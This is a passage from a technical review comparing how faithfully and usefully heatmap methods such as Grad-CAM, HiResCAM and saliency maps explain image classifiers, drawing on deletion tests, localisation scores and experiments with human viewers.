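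Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the fill. Either Grad-CAM or a method that combines gradients with attention values ranked first, depending on the fill, but the margins were well within the confidence intervals. There is stronger evidence that a bad fill can hide the difference between a heatmap and a random order. The network was right for only 57% of the scans, and the comparison didn't include a plain saliency map.

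Such fills are a problem because the network has never seen images like these. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, set randomly chosen pixels to zero in photographs from CIFAR-100. A ResNet's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 56.7% with 5% of the pixels missing, and to 41.8% with 10% missing. After they trained the same network further on images with random gaps, its accuracy was 73.1% on whole images and 73.0% with 10% missing. The remaining pixels therefore contained enough information to classify the images, and the original drop came from the unfamiliar gaps.

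### Single pixels and large patches

Removing the top 10% of a photograph's pixels, as ranked by a saliency map, scatters holes over much of the image, while doing the same with an activation map leaves one or two solid holes. If scattered holes disrupt a network's prediction more, the saliency map will get a better deletion curve even if its pixels are no more important.

Removing large patches may favour the activation map instead. In the 4 × 4 example with white fill, the saliency map did much better when the tester removed single pixels. Suppose the tester instead removes whole 2 × 2 patches, ranked by the sum of their values. The top left and bottom right patches both sum to 3.0 in the saliency map, so the ranking doesn't determine which to remove first. Removing the top left patch lowers the score to −1.25, the same as for Grad-CAM, but removing the bottom right patch lowers it only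 to −0.75. The saliency map did better on single pixels because it distinguishes pixels within a patch, and summing discards those differences. Grad-CAM loses no information in the sum because it has only one value per patch.

It is unclear whether this bias is large in practice. Poolpol and colleagues say that the size of the removed pieces affects such tests, but they varied only the fill.

The size of the object matters too. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 photographs of healthy and diseased crops, using a blurred copy of each photograph as the fill. The deletion areas for the two maps were 0.356 and 0.340, clearly worse than the 0.225 for a random order. The insertion areas were 0.932 and 0.925, slightly better than the 0.902 for a random order.

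Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it. Blurring one compact region therefore leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere, while blurring in random order damages every part of the leaf at once.

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) ran the same test on 200 photographs of hand signs, where the evidence is concentrated in the hand. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and its insertion area was 0.888, compared with 0.605. The two papers share two authors, a similar small network and the same test procedure, so they aren't independent evidence for Grad-CAM. But their similarity makes it clearer that the same method can score very well or worse than random depending on how much of the frame the evidence fills.

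### Retraining

One remedy for unfamiliar gaps is ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester removes the heatmap's top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. If the accuracy stays high, the heatmap has missed something that identifies the class.

This creates two new problems. The accuracy is measured on a different network, which may have learned to use evidence that the original did not use. The gaps can also reveal the class, because a giraffe-shaped hole is nearly as informative as the giraffe. Zheng and colleagues call this information leakage. ROAR is also slow, since every heatmap method needs its own training run.

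Zheng and colleagues checked which tests work by using heatmaps whose correct order they knew. They mixed increasing amounts of random noise into a Grad-CAM map, giving six versions from intact to pure noise. A good test should rank the intact map first and pure noise last. They did the same with a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, which gives a fine-grained map like a saliency map.

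The table shows the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the drop in accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels. A value of −1 means the test ranked the maps correctly, and 1 means it ranked them in reverse. The test in the third row removes only a random part of the top-ranked pixels. F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues propose, adds further training to this test.

| Test | Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet |
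|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all top-ranked pixels | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Removing a random part of them | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, the noisy maps scored better than the intact one under both plain removal and ROAR. This fits the difference between scattered and solid holes. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's blob and spreads the top-ranked pixels over the image, so removing them does more damage. The SmoothGrad map is already scattered, so noise changes its spread less. For ROAR, noise probably also blurs the outline of the hole, which then reveals less about the class. Plain removal got the order almost right for Grad-CAM on Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes), so the failure also depends on the images or the network.

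All four tests ranked the maps correctly when they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed others. Insertion therefore seems better than deletion, but the tests may have succeeded partly because a network can probably recognise one solid piece of a photograph more easily than scattered dots. Such a test would score a noisy map below one that highlights a single blob, even if the blob were in an unimportant place. For the same reason, it may favour activation maps over saliency maps.

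### Grad-CAM and the saliency map compared directly

Zheng and colleagues also used F-Fidelity to compare Grad-CAM with the plain saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. They first trained the network further on images with up to 10% of the pixels missing at random. Then they removed a random half of the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, but never more than 10% of the image. They averaged the result over 50 random draws and different numbers of highest-ranked pixels, and did the same with the lower-ranked pixels. If the map is faithful, accuracy should drop a lot when the highest-ranked pixels are removed and only a little when the others are.

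| Drop in accuracy, in percentage points | Grad-CAM | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet: highest-ranked pixels removed | 22.9 | 20.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet: lower-ranked pixels removed | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18: highest-ranked pixels removed | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18: lower-ranked pixels removed | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Grad-CAM did better on all four measures. On Tiny-ImageNet, the clearest difference is that the saliency map gave low ranks to more of the useful pixels than Grad-CAM did. On ImageNet, the last row is weak evidence because the two values differ by only 0.45 percentage points, about two of the 500 photographs tested. Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error for any of these averages. They also trained and tested the ImageNet network on the same images, so the drops in accuracy might differ for new photographs.

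The comparison doesn't include removing pixels in random order either, so it doesn't show how far each map is above chance. The two maps also differ both in the layer they use and in whether they multiply by activations, so the comparison can't show which difference helped Grad-CAM. ResNet-18 has a pooled head, so HiResCAM would have given the same map as Grad-CAM. The ImageNet result therefore supports activation maps in general, not Grad-CAM's averaging step.

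In an older and more often cited comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each photograph, recorded how much the class score changed, and used these changes as a reference map, called an occlusion map. They calculated the rank correlation between the occlusion map and each heatmap, averaged over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank all locations in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

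| Heatmap | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods, but a correlation of 0.254 is low, and the Grad-CAM maps don't account for most of the variation in the occlusion maps. Some disagreement is to be expected, because covering a patch is a large change and a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Occlusion also has the same weaknesses as deletion, since the network has not learned to handle covered patches.

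This comparison uses Guided Backpropagation instead of the plain gradient. Randomising the network's weights barely changes Guided Backpropagation's maps, so it is a weak substitute for a saliency map. CAM's score isn't directly comparable with Grad-CAM's, because CAM needs a network with a pooled head and Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16.

The location of the region that Grad-CAM marks seems to matter more than its smoothness. Restricting the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation to that region, which gives Guided Grad-CAM, raised the correlation with the occlusion map from 0.168 to 0.261, the highest of any method. An occlusion map made with patches is smooth, which could favor smooth heatmaps, but this can't be the whole explanation because Guided Grad-CAM is as fine-grained as Guided Backpropagation.

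### Grad-CAM and its variants

Much recent work compares Grad-CAM only with other activation maps. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) tested eight such methods, including a new one of their own, on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. DD-CAM searches for a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the network's top prediction. It switches off groups of feature maps and discards any group whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged. The search ends when removing any single remaining feature map would change the prediction. DD-CAM then weights each remaining map by how far the class score falls without it, and adds up the weighted maps as other activation-map methods do.

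One measure, average drop, multiplies the photograph by the heatmap and records how much the network's confidence falls. A small drop is good, because the bright parts of the heatmap should cover what the network uses.

| Average drop | Three networks with a pooled head | Three VGG networks | Two vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.139 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.153 | 0.191 | 0.785 |
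| Score-CAM | 0.165 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.192 | 0.241 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.856 |
| LayerCAM | 0.198 | 0.299 | 0.947 |

In ordinary convolutional networks, Grad-CAM performs close to the best methods and better than several later ones. DD-CAM leads by a small margin there, but it should do well on a test of how well the prediction is preserved, because it selects feature maps for that purpose. It also takes about 1.5 seconds per photograph on networks with a pooled head, compared with 0.02 seconds for Grad-CAM. In vision transformers, Grad-CAM fails badly on this test.

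The results for another variant, XGrad-CAM, show how imprecise such figures can be. XGrad-CAM also averages the gradient over each feature map, but gives more weight to the cells where the feature map is more active. With a pooled head the gradient is uniform, so XGrad-CAM should give practically the same map as Grad-CAM. Most of its results are the same, but the share of photographs where masking increased the network's confidence was 42.0% for Grad-CAM and 37.4% for XGrad-CAM. DD-CAM's share was 46.7%, so its lead over Grad-CAM on this measure is about as large as Grad-CAM's lead over XGrad-CAM, which should be close to zero.

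LayerCAM has the worst average drop in all three groups, although it was almost perfect when Rao and colleagues tested whether heatmaps stay dark over disconnected photographs. Average drop may partly favor large maps. Multiplying a photograph by a heatmap darkens everything outside the bright region, so a map that covers less leaves less of the photograph visible to the network. LayerCAM's maps were the sparsest of any method's in the VGG networks.

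The hand-sign photographs show a similar pattern. Grad-CAM++ marked mainly the fingers and had an average drop of 97.4%, whereas Grad-CAM marked the whole hand and some of its surroundings and had a drop of 53.7%. Ahmed and Syfullah take this to mean that the network also uses the surroundings. Average drop alone wouldn't establish that, but Grad-CAM also had the better deletion area (0.081 compared with 0.110), and deletion uses only the ranking of the pixels, so they may be right.

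Poolpol and colleagues found another reason for differences between methods. The deletion test normally tracks the probability of a single class, which favors heatmaps specific to that class. They therefore averaged each heatmap over all three classes, using absolute gradients, and repeated the test with patches blocked from attention. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. HiResCAM's hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421.

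Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on these scans therefore depended on its being class-discriminative. This could also affect comparisons with saliency maps, which usually change less from class to class. A saliency map may do worse on deletion because it includes pixels that matter for other classes, even if it correctly shows which pixels the network is sensitive to.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM on these scans, but its mathematical guarantee doesn't cover this network because a second transformer combines the slices of each scan before the final prediction.

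### Overlap with outlined objects

In the ImageNet localisation test, a model must predict an object's class and a box around it. The prediction counts as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps sufficiently with one that a person drew. To get a box from Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The saliency map result comes from Simonyan and colleagues, who added GrabCut, a segmentation step that separates an object from its background.

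The published error counts misclassified photographs as errors, whatever their heatmaps looked like. The last column of the table excludes them and gives the share of wrong boxes among correctly classified photographs.

| Heatmap | Network | Localisation error | Classification error | Wrong box, if the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map with GrabCut | VGG-16 | 61.12% | 30.38% | 44% |
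| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.51% | 30.38% | 38% |
| CAM | VGG-16 with a pooled head | 57.20% | 33.40% | 36% |

Grad-CAM located the object more often than the saliency method did, even though the saliency method also used GrabCut. Without GrabCut, the difference would probably have been larger, because a box around the saliency map's scattered dots tends to be too big or too small. CAM had a higher total error than Grad-CAM only because its altered network misclassified more photographs. When the class was right, CAM's boxes were slightly better.

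Overlap can be much lower on medical images. Khadka and colleagues computed activation maps for a DenseNet-121 on 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. They measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the box and the region the map marks, divided by the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of the marked region that lies inside the box, and recall is the share of the box that the marked region covers.

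| Heatmap | Intersection over union | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.263 | 0.307 | 0.692 |
| LayerCAM | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.567 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.204 |

More than 90% of the area that Grad-CAM marked was outside the radiologists' boxes. The coarse grid can't be the only reason, because DD-CAM uses the same layer. The methods also rank quite differently here than on average drop on ImageNet, where Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM. Khadka and colleagues didn't include a saliency map or a random map, so the X-ray results don't show which of the two main kinds of heatmap overlaps better with disease.

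A simpler test, called the pointing game, checks only whether the brightest point of the heatmap lies on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues used a stricter version in which the heatmap also had to stay weak for predicted classes that weren't in the photograph. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for the one competing method, which passes probabilities back through the network instead of gradients. Since a single point is enough, a map can do well while covering the wrong area.

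The Grad-CAM paper also compares its maps with records of where people looked when answering questions about photographs. For a network answering the same questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.136 over 1,374 question-photograph pairs. This is above chance but low, and a higher value might not be better, because a network can reach the right answer from parts of the photograph that people ignore.

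### What an overlap score measures

Draelos and Carin object that overlap tests the network as much as the heatmap, because the score depends both on whether the network used the object and on whether the heatmap shows what the network used. For the network that recognises cows from the meadow around them, a heatmap that wrongly marks the cow therefore scores higher than one that correctly marks the meadow.

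One such case is their variant of ResNet-34, where they measured an overlap score of 31.8 for Grad-CAM and only 29.1 for HiResCAM. But HiResCAM is provably exact for this network, so choosing the method with the higher overlap would mean choosing the less faithful one.

A likely reason is that averaging the gradient spreads importance over the whole object. A feature map for fur may be active all over a dog, while the final layer gives weight only to the cells around its head. HiResCAM then marks the head, while Grad-CAM marks all the fur, which is closer to the outline a person would draw.

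Comparing two heatmaps on the same network, as in the chest X-ray results, doesn't remove this problem. Any difference then comes from the heatmaps, but the one that follows the outline more closely may still be less faithful to the network. DD-CAM's high overlap with the radiologists' boxes is useful for locating disease. Showing that it also explains the network better would require separate evidence that the network based its diagnosis on the areas inside the boxes.

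## Experiments with human viewers

Deletion curves and overlap scores evaluate a heatmap without measuring what people learn from it. Experiments with viewers address this, but they measure different things. In some, people say which heatmap they prefer or which network they trust. In others, they name the class that a heatmap shows. Testing readability requires a harder task, in which people who have seen heatmaps try to predict the network's output or catch its mistakes.

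A heatmap that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 studies of what people can do with heatmaps. Müller warns that viewers often rate explanations highly without performing any better, and that the higher-rated of two methods can be the less useful one.

### Naming the class

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether viewers could tell which class a visualization showed. They chose photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained objects of exactly two classes and visualized each class separately. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, said which of the two classes each visualization showed. The test covered 90 photograph-class pairs, and 43 workers took part, giving nine answers in total for each visualization.

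| Picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Viewers who guess between two classes are right about 50% of the time. They also score about 50% if the pictures for both classes look the same, because a viewer who gives the same answer twice is right once. The scores for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet therefore fit the observation that their pictures hardly change with the class. Multiplying the pictures by Grad-CAM raised these scores by 17 and 8 percentage points, respectively, but workers still chose the wrong class almost 40% of the time.

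The experiment included neither a plain saliency map nor a plain Grad-CAM map, so it didn't directly test whether activation maps are easier to read than saliency maps, although people often cite it as evidence that they are. Both pictures in the main comparison contain Guided Backpropagation, whose output barely changes when the network's weights are randomised. The experiment shows that restricting a detailed picture to Grad-CAM's region makes the class easier to recognise, but not how well people recognise the class from the Grad-CAM map alone or whether they learn what the network used.

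### Trust ratings and votes

In a second experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 is more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL compared with AlexNet's 69.20. For each photograph, the workers saw one picture from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) through 0 (equal) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable). Both networks had classified every photograph correctly, so the workers could judge them only by the pictures.

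Workers favoured the better network with both methods, giving it an average rating of +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference between the two ratings.

The experiment used only one pair of networks, so it is hard to know what the workers were responding to. AlexNet's first filters are 11 × 11 pixels and move in steps of four, while VGG-16's are 3 × 3 and move in steps of one. VGG-16 may therefore produce a finer picture for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and workers may have trusted the finer picture. Guided Backpropagation's rating of +1.00 makes this more plausible, because its pictures look much the same whether or not the network has been trained. Comparing an untrained VGG-16 with a trained AlexNet would have helped settle the question.

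*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) also describes its experiment as a test of trust. Like Grad-CAM, the method gives each feature map a single weight, but it calculates the weight from positive gradients only. It also adjusts for the area over which the feature map is active, so that small objects don't fade next to large ones. Thirteen people with no knowledge of machine learning compared the two methods' maps for 250 ImageNet photographs, without knowing which map was which. Each photograph was worth one point, divided in proportion to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the answer "same" received 84.23.

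Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the network. But the viewers were told to choose the map that best described the object, so the vote measures how well each map seems to match the object. A map that covers a whole snake would probably win even if the network had used only the head. The photographs also came from the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best, for which trust in the network was nearly always justified. The vote therefore can't show whether either map would lower a viewer's trust when the network is wrong.

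### Judging size, smoothness and focus

Draelos and Carin asked viewers to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on their variant of ResNet-34, for which only HiResCAM is exact.

Workers saw the two maps side by side, in random order, for 250 photograph-class pairs. They said which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five workers answered each question about each pair, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people. They could also answer that the maps were equal, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

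| Class | Bigger: Grad-CAM | Bigger: HiResCAM | More focused: Grad-CAM | More focused: HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 67% | 27% | 80% | 13% |
| Aeroplane | 63% | 14% | 60% | 14% |
| Dog | 71% | 14% | 53% | 26% |
| Bus | 44% | 38% | 38% | 47% |
| Potted plant | 22% | 68% | 40% | 45% |

Workers more often called Grad-CAM smoother in all 20 classes, and they more often called it more focused on the object in every class except buses and potted plants. Grad-CAM, the less faithful map, therefore looked better by the standard most people would probably apply.

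The workers' judgements also didn't match Grad-CAM's error, which was largest for aeroplanes and smallest for sofas. Workers found Grad-CAM more focused by a wide margin in both classes. When a map highlights a compact region on an object, a viewer can't tell whether the averaging step created part of it.

In this experiment, Draelos and Carin measured how the maps look. They didn't ask which map people preferred or whether either map helped people understand the network.

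### Predicting the network's output

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested a plain saliency map and Grad-CAM in the same experiments. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 people per condition. Each person studied five photographs with the network's predictions and one kind of heatmap, then predicted the network's output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. Everyone did this three times.

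Removing the heatmaps for the test matters because a heatmap can reveal the network's prediction. Without them, viewers could succeed only by learning something about the network that applied to new photographs. Some people saw no heatmaps at all, and others saw a map of where people tend to look first, computed without the network. The second group's results show whether having any heatmap makes people try harder.

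In one task, the network was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In another, the network distinguished two plant families by details of their leaves, such as veins and edges. The last task used a ResNet-50 that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the predictions shown were wrong, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tasks.

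| Shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map computed without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM was far better than no heatmap at revealing that the network relied on the background, while the saliency map's improvement was not statistically significant. For the leaves, the saliency map improved significantly on no heatmap and Grad-CAM didn't, but their averages differ by only two percentage points. Colin and colleagues compared each method with no heatmap, not with each other, so the leaf result is weak evidence that the saliency map is better there.

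Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit features of different sizes. This fits Grad-CAM's lower resolution, since a patch of snow covers many cells of its grid and a leaf vein may be thinner than one cell. Gradient times Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, didn't help viewers more than the plain gradient did, so multiplication alone can't explain Grad-CAM's lead with the huskies.

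No heatmap significantly improved predictions for the foxes. This may be because a heatmap can show that the network used an animal's ears, but not whether their shape, size or colour mattered. To test this explanation, Colin and colleagues used an automated measure of how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more similar, and the similarity was high for every method on the foxes. A finer map of the ears would probably have the same problem.

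Colin and colleagues also argue that a wrong heatmap is worse than none, because the map computed without the network lowered accuracy for the huskies. But it raised accuracy for the leaves, and both changes were small.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), reports a similar limit for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which differs from both plain maps. In their online experiment, LRP maps helped people notice some features that the network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. Knowing that a feature matters isn't enough to predict the output, which also depends on how the network weighs that feature against the rest of the image.

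### Where people look

A map of where people look is easy for other people to understand, but it describes the viewers rather than the network. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such maps would work as explanations of a network, using eye-tracking recordings for 144 ImageNet photographs. In one condition, people named the object aloud as quickly as possible. In the other, they typed an explanation of why the photograph belonged to its class, as if for a young child.

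Liu and colleagues then ran deletion and insertion tests on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, treating the human attention maps as heatmaps. The human maps were less faithful than those of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Maps from people explaining did better than maps from people only naming the object. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people looking for just enough evidence when they name an object and for as much as possible when they explain.

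The result was different for object detection, in which a network finds every object in an image and draws a box around it. Forty-nine people searched for vehicles in one set of 160 driving scenes, and 27 people did so in another. Their attention maps were mostly more faithful to two detection networks than the existing gradient-based maps were, although the viewers knew nothing about how the networks worked. The exception was the deletion test on one network, Faster-RCNN, whose fragmented heatmaps may have distorted the scores.

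Liu and colleagues suggest that people and detection networks use similar features, which existing heatmaps capture poorly. People and classifiers seem to differ more. Resemblance to human attention alone therefore can't show whether a heatmap is faithful, since that may also depend on the network and the task.

### The claimed trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability

Selvaraju and colleagues claim that a more faithful heatmap is typically less interpretable. The comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM seems to support this only if "interpretable" means that the map looks like the object, since the exact HiResCAM map looked rougher and less focused on the object. If the network used one end of a sofa and the smoother Grad-CAM map covers all of it, the smoother map is less readable, because a viewer will easily conclude that the network used the whole sofa.

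Colin and colleagues give more direct evidence, because they measured both faithfulness and how much each heatmap helped viewers. They found a weak, possibly negative relationship between the two. Some of the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. But they measured faithfulness with deletion curves, which can rank methods differently depending on the value that replaces deleted pixels, so the weak relationship may partly reflect errors in those scores.

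The designs of the networks allow a comparison without deletion curves. The husky task used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and the fox task used ResNet-50. Both have a pooled head, so Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives each cell's exact share of the class score. In this limited sense, the maps were equally faithful in both tasks, but Grad-CAM helped viewers more than any other method with the huskies and less than any other method with the foxes. Exactness at the last layer therefore didn't determine whether the maps were useful. Their usefulness seems to have depended more on whether knowing the location answered the viewers' question.

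Liu and colleagues also tried to make heatmaps more like human attention. Their method starts from the same activations and gradients as Grad-CAM and adjusts eight parameters, which control how much positive and negative values count and how much to smooth the map. For the classifiers, the adjusted maps looked more like human attention but were slightly less faithful in most tests. For the detection networks, the adjustment improved both the resemblance and nearly all the faithfulness scores, so making a map more like human attention does not always make it less faithful.

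### Trust in wrong predictions

A useful heatmap should make people more doubtful when the network is wrong. *HIVE* (2021) reports experiments with nearly 1,000 participants on Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to interpret. The explanations raised people's trust even in incorrect predictions and weren't distinct enough for people to tell which predictions were correct.

One task in *HIVE* showed people a photograph with a heatmap for each of four possible classes. According to Müller, the classes had neutral labels such as "class 1", so the heatmaps were the only clue to the right answer. People did better than random guessing, but Müller points out that this is a very weak standard, because it doesn't show that heatmaps add anything to what people can already tell from a photograph and its ordinary labels.

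Müller suggests that people probably accepted wrong predictions because the heatmaps looked almost identical to those for correct ones. Grad-CAM's formula makes this likely when one object fills most of the photograph. The map for a wrong class may still highlight that object, since the feature maps that respond to it often support several similar classes, and rescaling hides how low the class score is. If the object is an animal, viewers may take the highlighting as evidence for the wrong breed.

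In several other experiments in Müller's review, heatmaps made people agree with a network more often without making them more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that heatmaps made people less accurate at judging adversarial photographs of dog breeds. The viewers were mostly unfamiliar with the breeds, and the heatmaps seem to have nudged them towards the network's wrong answers. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023), heatmaps made people agree more with the network's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

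### Which tasks heatmaps help with

Müller uses "saliency maps" for heatmaps of every kind. Grad-CAM is the most common and appears in 57.4% of the 68 studies reviewed. SmoothGrad appears in 20.6%, and Müller doesn't single out plain gradients. The review's overall results therefore apply more to activation maps than to saliency maps in the narrow sense.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared heatmaps with showing no explanation. Among these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found a harmful effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. They also don't measure the size of an effect. For instance, Müller lists the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues among those in which heatmaps helped, although Alqaraawi's team concluded that they gave very limited help with new images.

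The viewer's task explains the mixed results better than the choice of heatmap does.

| Viewer's task | Did heatmaps help? |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in the network | Usually |
| Predicting which of two similar classes a network will confuse | No |
| Classifying photographs of everyday objects | No convincing evidence |
| Classifying medical or sonar images as an expert | Usually not |
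| Learning to distinguish similar classes, with heatmaps as feedback | Yes |

In tasks about the network, heatmaps usually helped more when its prediction was wrong. People may expect the network to find an easy photograph easy too, and a heatmap may show them that the network relied on something else. In tasks about the image, heatmaps helped only when the prediction was right, because they could then direct people to the relevant part. Someone using a classifier at work usually doesn't know whether its prediction is right, so it is hard to tell whether a heatmap will help or mislead them.

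Even when people look for faults, heatmaps reveal some kinds better than others. After their randomisation tests, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment that asked people whether they would recommend a network for sale. Müller reports that heatmaps made people's judgements more realistic when the network relied on a misleading feature of the training images. Heatmaps didn't help when the training labels were wrong or some of the network's weights had been reset, because people tended to ignore them and judge by the predicted labels. People can therefore miss that a network has lost its training even when the heatmap visibly changes.

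Professional developers also described problems in interviews. Heatmaps helped them form and test ideas about what a network was using, but some stopped looking for further faults after finding a plausible one in a few examples. People also tended to assume, wrongly, that the features highlighted in correctly classified images were relevant and that those in misclassified images were irrelevant.

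### Doctors and other experts

Expertise might protect people from these errors, but few experiments have tested this. Specialists in the subject of the images took part in only 8.8% of the studies in Müller's review, while at least 61.8% used people without training. The review doesn't cover later studies because its literature search took place in February 2024.

Müller cites three studies of medical image classification in which heatmaps usually didn't improve experts' performance compared with having no explanation (Sayres et al., 2019; Jungmann et al., 2023; Jin et al., 2024). The same was true of experts who looked for mines in sonar images.

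Sayres and colleagues found that heatmaps helped medical experts decide whether a disease was present only when the network's prediction was correct. On normal images, heatmaps could lead the experts to diagnose a disease that wasn't there. Even the heatmap of a normal image has a brightest region, and an expert who expects that region to mark a sign of disease may see one there.

Puri and colleagues (2019) gave experienced chess players heatmaps of the board to help them choose a move. One kind of heatmap improved their play, but two others made it worse, and players could miss important pieces that a heatmap did not mark. Heatmaps suit chess unusually well because much of the difficulty is knowing where to look. A heatmap adds little when a doctor has already found a shadow on an X-ray and has to decide what it is.

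## Reports from use: finding faults, medical images and newer networks

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on the top 250 results for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Grad-CAM marked people's faces and hair, and the network mislabelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

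The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Its Grad-CAM maps marked a nurse's short sleeves and a doctor's white coat and stethoscope.

The retraining is better evidence than the maps that the network relied on gender. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so Grad-CAM's averaging could have highlighted faces that the network didn't use. Even a correct map would show only that the face mattered, not that the network was responding to gender. If the network had relied on the background rooms, a better mix of men and women in the training images would probably have changed little.

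The paper doesn't make clear whether the two accuracies come from the same test images. If the first test set was less balanced, the real gain was probably larger than eight percentage points, because a network that relies on gender does worse on balanced images.

Selvaraju and colleagues didn't compute a saliency map for this network. One would probably have put dots on the face, but also on the edges of the coat and the background, making the fault harder to spot. Grad-CAM's coarse grid did little harm here because a face usually covers several cells. A saliency map might have been more useful if the network had relied on something small, such as a name badge.

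### The wrong organ in chest CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of X-ray cross-sections, called slices. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) describes AxialNet, a network that scores every slice for 80 abnormalities and averages the scores over the slices. The paper compares Grad-CAM with HiResCAM for the same network, scan and abnormality.

For three lung abnormalities, including ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung), HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart or the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have concluded that the network was relying on the wrong part of the body. HiResCAM's proof applies to this network, so Grad-CAM is wrong wherever the two disagree. For three other abnormalities, both maps looked reasonable.

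The paper suggests that these lung abnormalities activate feature maps that respond to light grey. The heart is a lighter grey than the lung tissue next to it, so those feature maps are even more active over the heart. Grad-CAM gives each feature map one weight for the whole slice, so it can't discount the heart. Draelos and Carin show two more lung findings for which Grad-CAM made the same network appear to rely on the heart and body wall.

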